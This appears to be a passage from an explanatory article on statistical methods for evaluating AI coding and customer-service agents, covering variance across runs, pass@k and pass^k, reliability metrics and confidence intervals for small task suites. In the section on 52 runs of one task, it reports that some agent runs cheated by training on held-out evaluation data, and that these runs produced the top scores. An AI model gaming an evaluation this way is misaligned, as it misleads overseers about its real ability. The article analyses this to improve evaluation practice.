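Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the runs token by token to find where two runs of the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32, respectively. A run is thousands of tokens long, so even token 56 falls within about the first 1%. Everything the model writes afterward depends partly on the token that differed.

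In one task, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a popular web framework, so that programs could loop over the pages of a long list. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the agent guessed the right file and searched only there, but it inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the surrounding code more carefully and solved the task.

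Early divergence explains how two runs can end differently but not how often they do, since nearly every pair of runs diverges early and most still end with the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect the variation to grow as tasks get longer, because small differences have more steps in which to build up. That is plausible, but they did not compare long tasks with short ones, and a longer run also gives the agent more chances to notice a mistake and recover. Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the model's context, whereas many commercial scaffolds summarize the older parts to save space. These summaries can also vary between runs, and the study leaves their effect to future work.

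### How many full passes a comparison needs

Suppose a developer changes an agent and runs the old and new versions K times each on these 500 tasks to see whether the average score has improved. If σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/K).

At the usual 5% significance level, the developer accepts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true improvement of exactly that size would pass this test only half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true improvement has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still. An improvement of δ therefore has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/K), and solving for K gives

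K = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 2 × 7.84 × 2.25/4, or 8.8, which rounds up to 9 full passes per agent. A 1-point improvement takes 35.3, so 36 passes. Bjarnason and colleagues give these numbers for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed:

| Standard deviation from pass to pass | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
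|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 passes | 2 passes | 1 pass |
| 1.5 points | 36 passes | 9 passes | 2 passes |
| 1.8 points | 51 passes | 13 passes | 3 passes |

With one pass per agent and σ at 1.5 points, the same formula gives 5.9 points as the smallest improvement that a developer has an 80% chance of detecting. For a 95% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, a developer needs 15 passes per agent, compared with 9 for an 80% chance.

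The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula treats σ as known. If a developer estimates σ from the same passes, the 9 becomes about 10. A developer with only one pass per agent cannot estimate σ from it and would have to use a value from earlier tests of a similar agent.

Nine passes of 500 tasks are 4,500 runs per agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard dated September 1, lists a cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5 and $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, nine passes cost about $5,800 for Claude Opus 5 and $450 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 36 passes cost about $23,000 and $1,800. An AI company can afford this, but a university group testing ten variants of an agent may not be able to.

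All of these numbers apply only to benchmark accuracy on the fixed 500 tasks. The formula is Miller's formula for comparing two agents with D, the task-to-task variance of their true difference, set to zero. For a claim about bug-fixing in general, the formula must include D. If the true difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, D is 0.04, and the standard error of the comparison never falls below √(0.04/500), or 0.9 points, however many passes the developer runs. The smallest detectable improvement is then 2.5 points. Even 9,000 passes might therefore not show that the new version is better at fixing bugs in general, although the 9 passes would show that it is better on these 500.

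### At least one success, or success every time

Repeated runs of each task also provide two statistics that a single run cannot. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, both averaged over the tasks. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1.

The obvious way to estimate pass^2 for a task is to square its observed success rate. This gives too high an answer on average, because squaring exaggerates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones. The usual estimators avoid the problem by counting combinations. If a task has c successes in m runs, then

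pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The first formula is 1 minus the share of these choices that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator computes both for every task and averages them separately over the tasks.

If an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to pick two of the runs. Both runs succeeded in 6 of these pairs, only one succeeded in 24, and both failed in 15. So pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%, and pass@2 is (6 + 24)/45, or 67%. For k = 5, 6 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 98%, while pass^5 is 0 because only four runs succeeded.

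For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 (the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts) was 52.9%, and pass^5 (the share solved in all five) was 15.5%. The last two figures are well away from what they would have been if the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt (88% and 0.5%), or if it always solved the same 34.4% of tasks (34.4% for both).

Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues read this as a sign that better models are more consistent, but their own data complicate the point. The largest gain from retrying in the whole study, 24.9 points from pass@1 to pass@5, also belongs to Devstral-2, this time in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Consistency seems to depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. (The paper's introduction describes the 24.9 points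 as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That gap is larger, and for DeepSWE-preview it is already 37.4 points.)

The statistic a reader needs depends on how they plan to use the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats success in a single attempt, success when retries are available, and consistency across attempts as three different questions.

pass@1 suits a user who gives the agent a job once and then works with whatever comes back. The "1" refers to the number of attempts in use, not to the number of runs in the evaluation, and more runs make the estimate better. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), for example, labels its scores correctly as pass@1 averaged over eight runs per task. (The benchmark has only ten tasks, though. The top score of 38.8% and the next one of 33.8% are 31 and 27 successes in 80 runs.)

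pass@k suits a user who can afford several attempts and can tell which of them worked. A mathematician with a proof checker is in this position, and so is a programmer with a thorough set of tests. Without such a check, the user has five candidate repairs and no way to choose, and pass@5 promises more than they will get. The test need not be perfect. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations on graphics processors, picks each agent's fastest correct program out of three by its speed on hidden inputs. Picking by speed on the public inputs instead gave almost identical results. Even there, the comparison considered only programs that had already passed the benchmark's full checks, which the agent itself cannot see.

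pass^k suits an agent that does the same kind of job again and again with nobody checking, such as one that processes refunds. An agent that handles a given type of refund correctly 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. There are other measures of consistency, but pass^k is easy to interpret because it describes an event that the user cares about.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. These terms can mislead because both bounds change with k. If every task has some chance of success, however small, pass@k rises toward 100% as k grows. Readers therefore need the value of k to interpret a published pass@k or pass^k.

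A best-of-several score should not be reported as pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt, because an agent could then outrank a better one just by having more retries. Reporting DeepSWE-preview's best-of-several score of 52.9% as pass@1 would put it 18 points ahead of Devstral-2 in the same scaffold. Devstral-2's actual pass@1 score was half a point higher, at 34.9% to 34.4%.

A less obvious version of the same error is to run several full passes and publish the best one. The best of ten passes is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.3 points when σ is 1.5. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, the best pass scored 26.4%, compared with an average of 23.9%. SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark that runs every model in the same scaffold, warns against both practices. A developer can make this error without intending to deceive, by rerunning an evaluation after a disappointing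 score and stopping after a good one.

### What 52 runs of one task add

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate on any single task. If the agent solves the task half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) instead ran one task many times.

The agent receives a working program that trains a statistical model to predict which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. It may run up to 40 experiments to improve the program. The researchers score the result on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the starting program gives 0.715. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, the AUC measures how good each result is.

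In the main experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was typically 0.0107, so rerunning an agent usually changed the result more than switching to another agent would. When the researchers compared two agents with the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. By the power formula above, telling the scaffolds apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

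A difference between models was still detectable. With a larger model from the same family, the three scaffolds scored 0.0091 higher on average, which is 7.1 standard errors. But someone who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

All 302 runs that followed the task's rules improved on the starting program, the weakest by only 0.0007. A pass-or-fail grader that recorded only whether the program improved would have passed all of these runs, and the six agents would have looked perfect and identical.

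The other ten runs broke the rules. Five trained the model on data reserved for evaluation, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. These ten runs include the seven highest scores in the experiment, and without them the best score drops from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A behavior that occurs in about 3% of runs has only a 28% chance of appearing in ten runs of a task, and an 82% chance in 52. Ten passes over 500 tasks could find equally rare behavior somewhere among their 5,000 runs, but would give only a poor estimate of how often it occurs on any one task. Cheating matters most to anyone who keeps the highest score of several attempts, since that score is the most likely to come from a run that cheated.

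Choosing the best of several attempts works well once the cheating runs are excluded. The best rule-abiding program out of three attempts, selected with the data the agent was allowed to use, had a median score 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. That is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six agents. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. Three attempts are therefore enough to get a better program, but far too few to decide which agent is best.

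This design is limited to a single task, so it provides no estimate of between-task variance, and its run counts should not be copied to other work. Even flights from the following year, 2007, were different enough that the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

### Whether this holds for the strongest agents

The models in both studies are well behind the best current ones. The highest score among the 12 SWE-bench configurations was 63.8%, while Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Scores near 100% can vary less between runs, because the standard deviation of a full pass cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, this limit is 2.2 points for a score of 63.5% and 0.8 points for a score of 97%.

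That doesn't make the leaders easier to rank, because the gaps between them have also shrunk. The top two are three tasks apart. If their scores varied as much as possible between runs, confirming that gap would take more than 25 full runs of each.

Newer studies with stronger models have mostly used three to five passes, and their total scores tend to be stable. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of 45 tasks in each of three identical passes. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of physical engineering problems, Claude Opus 5.5 ran three times in each of several scaffolds, and the standard deviation of its average score was between 0.3 and 1.8 points. This is close to the 0.7 to 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, although a standard deviation from three passes is uncertain by about half its size. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications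 that change over time, also calls its three-pass estimates coarse and says gaps of about one point do not establish a ranking.

Results on single tasks are less predictable than total scores. *PLE* reports substantial variation from run to run on individual tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), the quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100 across five runs with the mid-range model GLM-5.1, but 16 of the 32 test items passed in some runs and failed in others. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make newer models much more consistent. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran two coding models twice at that setting and found that 11.5% and 12.7% of the tasks changed their result. These rates are about half the rate implied by DeepSWE-preview's scores, but on a 500-task benchmark they would still give the total score a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

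Some strong agents are now almost completely consistent on tasks that are easy for them. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 42 of the 50 tasks every time. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, a gain of 0.8 points, compared with DeepSWE-preview's gain of 18.5 points from five attempts. More attempts would do little for GPT-6 Astra because it keeps failing the same few tasks.

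Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found a similar pattern on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, another web framework. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (a pass@1 of 92%) and solved 20 of the tasks at least once in three attempts (a pass@3 of 95%). Three of its five failures were on the one task it never solved.

Variation between runs reappears on harder tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven recent models five times each on 100 programming tasks selected for difficulty. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 500 task attempts per model. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied from run to run, but its total score hardly changed.

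The mechanism that Bjarnason and colleagues describe still operates in the strongest agents, but the size of its effect depends on the benchmark. Scores vary little when an agent solves nearly every task and more when many tasks are at the edge of its ability. The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points and the figure of 9 passes therefore should not be generalized to all agents and benchmarks. An evaluator can instead run a few full passes, estimate σ for the specific agent and benchmark, and use that estimate in the formula.

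Several benchmarks have adopted repeated runs. According to *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026), the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, requires at least five runs per task. The DeepSWE benchmark, which is unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview, uses four. Senior SWE-Bench moved to three in July 2026 and now publishes pass@3 and pass^3 alongside pass@1 (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Three runs are enough to notice an unstable agent, but by the formula, with σ at 1.5 points, they can reliably detect only differences of 3.4 points or more.

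Repeating runs on the same machines also does not reveal effects that those machines have on every run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits on memory and processing power than with the strictest limits. This was partly because strict limits shut down runs that briefly used too much memory. Generous limits also let the agent use heavier software to solve tasks it otherwise could not. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, though it did not measure by how much, and it suggests spreading runs over several days.

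Flaws in the tasks are even harder to detect by repeating runs. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and the leak of benchmark material into training data. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. Flawed tests and leaked material make an agent look more consistent than it is, because a test that rejects correct repairs will reject them in all ten passes, and a model that has memorized a solution can reproduce it every time.

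## Fourteen models run five times per task: equal averages, different failures

Two agents can have the same benchmark accuracy and fail in different ways. Suppose the steady agent from the earlier example always solves the same six tasks out of ten, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Over five runs of each task, the steady agent succeeds every time on six tasks and never on the other four. The erratic agent succeeds two, three or four times on most tasks, and gets the same result all five times on only about one task in eleven.

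If new requests resemble the test tasks closely enough to sort, a deployer can have a person handle the kinds that the steady agent fails and leave the rest to the agent. This doesn't work with the erratic agent, but retries do help it, unlike the steady agent. It succeeds at least once in three attempts 94% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision with no way to check which attempt succeeded, a majority vote over five runs raises its success rate only to 68%.

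*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts at the same request and denies it in the other two. Customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, and the airline could face legal claims. Inconsistency does less harm in a coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its suggestions before they take effect.

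### The experiment and its twelve measures

The Princeton University researchers tested agents built on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's public validation set and 26 tasks from τ-bench. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks with a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database. The grader then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

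Each agent ran every task five times under the same conditions, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also tested the agents with reworded instructions, with faults injected into 20% of tool calls, and with changed data formats, such as different date styles and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. In total, the study included more than 500 benchmark runs, or about 18 for each pairing of model and benchmark.

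Rabanser and colleagues use these data to compute twelve measures in four groups: consistency (four measures), robustness, predictability and safety. All twelve range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

*Outcome consistency* depends only on whether runs succeed or fail. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. Computed from their true success rates, the steady agent's score is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0.04.

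*Trajectory consistency* has two versions, both of which compare every pair of runs of the same task. The distributional version compares how often the agent took each type of action. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. The sequential version compares the order of the actions. For each pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer list. The score is 1 minus the average of these results. If an agent checks the stock, charges the card and ships the order in one run, then swaps the first two steps in another, the distributional score is 1 and the sequential score is 0.33, because two of the three steps have to change.

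*Resource consistency* covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside services. For each, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise e to the negative of that average. If each standard deviation is half its mean, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

The other eight measures are simpler to state:

| Group | Measure | Definition |
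|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Fault, environment and prompt robustness (three measures) | Accuracy with faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among tasks with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a task the agent solved got a higher confidence rating than one it failed |
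| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, in tasks that have any |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

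The formula for outcome consistency has changed since the first version of the paper in February 2026. That version divided the sample variance of a task's results by p(1 − p). With five runs, this ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted as no more consistent than three. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing the study, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% using the old formula. If negative scores counted as zero, these figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

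### How much less reliability improved than accuracy

Fortune (2026) reported that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer service benchmark. It appears to have swapped the two benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, and barely any on GAIA, the general benchmark.

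Individual agents show the same pattern. The GAIA figures below come from Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, and the τ-bench figures come from its pages on *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, a weak agent | 20.0% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GAIA, a strong agent | 71.5% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
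| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On GAIA, the strong agent solves more than three times as many questions as the weak one, but its outcome consistency is slightly lower. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 leads by 0.11 in overall reliability, and nearly all of that lead comes from predictability, where it scores 0.70 against 0.38. It is only slightly more consistent, and it is less robust.

The results differed by measure. Most agents coped well with injected faults, but rewording the instructions made some of them much less accurate, especially on GAIA. Agents were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration) but mostly worse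 at telling which of their answers were wrong (discrimination).

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

The original airline set in τ-bench has 50 tasks. Cuadron and colleagues audited them and found problems in 24, including wrong answers in the key, answers that contradicted the airline's stated policy, and instructions too vague to have one correct outcome. Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26 tasks and compared these with the results on all 50.

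A wrong answer key makes a well-informed agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent solves a task correctly and reports 95% confidence. The squared error that enters the Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025, if the key is correct, but 0.95², or about 0.90, if the key is wrong and the solution is marked as a failure. If this happens on ten of 50 tasks, an agent that solved all of them appears to succeed 80% of the time while reporting 95% confidence.

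On the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose for every agent and predictability improved for almost every agent, mostly through better calibration. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, which is expected because a wrong answer key usually makes a task look like a consistent failure. Dropping 24 tasks also changes the mix of easy and hard ones, so the comparison is imperfect. The researchers later raised the problem with NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

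The agents still judged their own work poorly with better answer keys. On the sound tasks, GPT-5.2 has a discrimination score of 0.57 and Claude 3 Haiku has 0.41, while guessing would give 0.5.

### Consistency that comes from failing

Outcome consistency is only partly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all their measures as independent of it. An agent that fails every run is perfectly consistent, and more generally an agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.35 for Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench and 0.04 for GPT-5.2's.

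The published scores for these two agents fit three runs of each task rather than five, with 16 successes in 78 runs for Claude 3 Haiku and 47 for GPT-5.2. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 whichever way it leans, so it is possible to work backward to the number of tasks of each kind:

| Agent | Solved every time | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1–3 tasks | 7 tasks | 16–18 tasks |
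| GPT-5.2 | 12–13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7–8 tasks |

The two agents have nearly equal outcome consistency because they have nearly the same number of mixed tasks. But a company could hand over a dozen tasks to GPT-5.2 and at most three to Claude 3 Haiku.

In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues recommended the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), for agents. It takes accuracy into account because it compares W, the variance within tasks, with the total, which also includes B, the variance between tasks. Outcome consistency depends on W alone, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), which averages to 1 − 4W over tasks. An agent that rarely succeeds has little variance of either kind. Its small W gives it a high outcome consistency, but W can still be a large share of the total, which makes the intraclass correlation low. From the counts above, the intraclass correlation is about 0.46 for Claude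 3 Haiku and 0.69 for GPT-5.2.

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of the questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, with a correlation of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues take the higher correlation as a sign that the gain in accuracy is genuine. But their figures imply that W rose from 0.044 to 0.094, which would make GPT-5 the less consistent agent by outcome consistency, at about 0.62 to GPT-4o's 0.83. Both rankings are valid because W indicates how often a repeated request will get a different result, while the correlation indicates whether success depends on the task or on luck.

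Mustahsan and colleagues also tested eight models on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark on finding and combining facts from several documents, with 64 runs per question. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. GPT-5 with web search was the most accurate, at 77%, and had the lowest correlation. GPT-4o with web search was correct 64% of the time and had the highest correlation. W was also larger for GPT-5 here, so the more accurate agent was less consistent by both measures.

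Mustahsan and colleagues use guidelines from medical research, under which a correlation of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.50 is poor. These labels are easy to misuse for agents because the correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding trivial and impossible tasks to a benchmark raises B and lowers W, which raises the correlation even though the agent has not changed. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise reporting the correlation together with accuracy and within-task variance.

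### How many runs the estimates need

Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimated correlation falls as runs accumulate. They conclude that it becomes stable after 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier levels of GAIA and after about 32 on the hardest. Much of this fall comes from their formula. They estimate B as the variance of the questions' average scores, but with T runs per question those averages still contain some luck, which adds W/T to the variance. The usual estimator subtracts this amount. Applying the subtraction to their published two-run estimates gives:

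| Model and GAIA level | Two runs, as published | Two runs, corrected | 64 runs, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, Level 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, Level 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In five of the six cases, two runs give nearly the same result as 64. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where there were few successes to analyze. The two-run figures may be averages over many pairs of runs, in which case a single pair would be noisier. Even so, 8 to 32 runs looks like more than most evaluators need for this purpose. The number of tasks limits precision more than the number of runs does. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest aiming for a standard error of 0.03 or less. With the 26 questions of Level 3 and a correlation of 0.63,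 the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.07 even with many more runs.

The estimate of outcome consistency has a similar bias. With K runs, it is too high on average by (1 − C)/K, where C is the true score. With five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, and a task with an even chance of success would score 0.20 instead of 0. An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1. This correction matters most when the agents being compared have different numbers of runs.

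Five runs are thus enough to estimate an agent's average consistency over a benchmark, though with only 26 tasks the estimate is still imprecise. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, GPT-5.2's outcome consistency on τ-bench has a standard error of about 0.07, so its lead of 0.03 over Claude 3 Haiku is weak evidence that it is more consistent. On GAIA's 165 questions, the standard error would be closer to 0.03.

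Five runs are too few to show that an agent solves a task reliably. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will succeed in all five runs 59% of the time, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. A company that wants to hand over only the tasks an agent always solves would need to run each task many more times.

### Whether the finding holds up

Weak agents gain some consistency just by failing the same tasks every time, so part of the lag in reliability could be an artifact. An agent that improves from 20% accuracy to 70% loses much of that advantage, and its consistency depends more on tasks it can sometimes solve. The GAIA results allow a rough check. Four of the six agents with the highest consistency scores have an accuracy below 35%, which suggests that the advantage is real. When the scores are corrected for this bias (assuming five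 runs) and converted to the intraclass correlation, the six agents range from 0.34 to 0.59, still with no clear relationship to accuracy. The most accurate of them, at 74.7%, scores 0.41. The finding holds after the adjustment, though only among six agents picked for their high consistency.

Predictability has the opposite problem, because it can rise with accuracy even when an agent gets no better at judging whether its answers are right. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, so its score improves whenever it solves more tasks. GPT-5.2 leads Claude 3 Haiku by 0.32 in this score and by 0.40 in accuracy. Robustness is hard to interpret for weak agents because it is a ratio of two small numbers. Claude 3 Haiku solves about five of the 26 tasks on average, so its accuracy can't fall much when conditions get worse. The single reliability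 score therefore combines measures that rise with accuracy and others that can fall as accuracy rises, so the separate measures are more informative.

A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, endorses the study but asks whether the twelve measures are correlated, which would make the overall score count the same property twice. The reviewer also objects to equal weighting, since a bank and a research assistant's user care about different failures, and doubts the agents' self-reported confidence and the use of a language model to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also tested only one scaffold per benchmark and note that temperature 0 might make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

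A revised version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusion. It adds releases up to May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the gains in reliability over 24 months as small. Stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra. Its steady results on desktop tasks suggest that inconsistency can largely disappear once a benchmark becomes easy for an agent.

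In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they could be wrong. Extending their results in a straight line gives perfect reliability in about three years, although they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences. It takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. Five full passes of GAIA's validation set provide 825 runs.

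## The UK AI Security Institute's model for suites with few tasks

Many agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks than GAIA's 165. MLE-bench consists of 75 data science competitions, and a tool-use benchmark from the software company LangChain has 20 tasks. Evaluators pay to build each task and again every time an agent runs it. *HiBayES*, the paper in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduces its statistical method for suites with few tasks, reports that the computing needed to solve a single task often costs hundreds of dollars.

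The ordinary standard error relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. A small suite produces few results, and they are not independent if the tasks come from a few sources.

### Ten successes in ten tasks

Suppose an agent passes all ten tasks in a suite, with one run each. As with any perfect score, the textbook standard error is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. Three other methods avoid this result:

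- The Wilson interval contains every success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate instead of the score. If the true rate were 72%, the standard error on ten tasks would be 14 points, and a perfect score would be 1.96 standard errors away.
- The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, contains every rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one with a probability of at least 2.5%. An agent with a success rate just above 69% passes ten tasks in a row 2.5% of the time.
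- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution of success rates that the evaluator considers plausible before seeing any results. The evaluator updates it with the results and reports the middle 95% of the updated distribution.

| Method | 9 of 10 tasks | 10 of 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 71% to 109% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 60% to 98% | 72% to 100% |
| Exact | 56% to 99.7% | 69% to 100% |
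| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 59% to 98% | 72% to 99.8% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from between 0 and 100%, and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate with 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks. With 100 tasks, textbook intervals meant to cover the true rate 95% of the time covered it 92.5% of the time. A direct calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 77% with ten tasks and 50% with three.

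The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly resamples the observed results, also fell short. It can't show the uncertainty in a perfect score, because every resample of ten successes is ten successes. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

Miller recommended the textbook formula for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands, but they deliberately don't set a minimum number of tasks for using it safely. Evaluators don't need one, because the Wilson interval takes no extra effort and gives nearly the same answer on large benchmarks. For 350 successes on 500 tasks, the Wilson interval is 65.8% to 73.9%, and the textbook interval is 66.0% to 74.0%.

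A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that one agent is better than another. If one agent passes ten of ten tasks and another passes eight, the first has an 89% chance of having the higher true success rate, assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand. This calculation ignores that both agents faced the same tasks, but Bowyer and colleagues also have a paired version that can account for this.

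None of the intervals in the table accounts for repeated runs. An agent that passes ten tasks five times each has 50 successes in 50 runs. The Wilson formula would give an interval from 93% to 100% for this result, which is far too narrow for generalized accuracy.

### How HiBayES works

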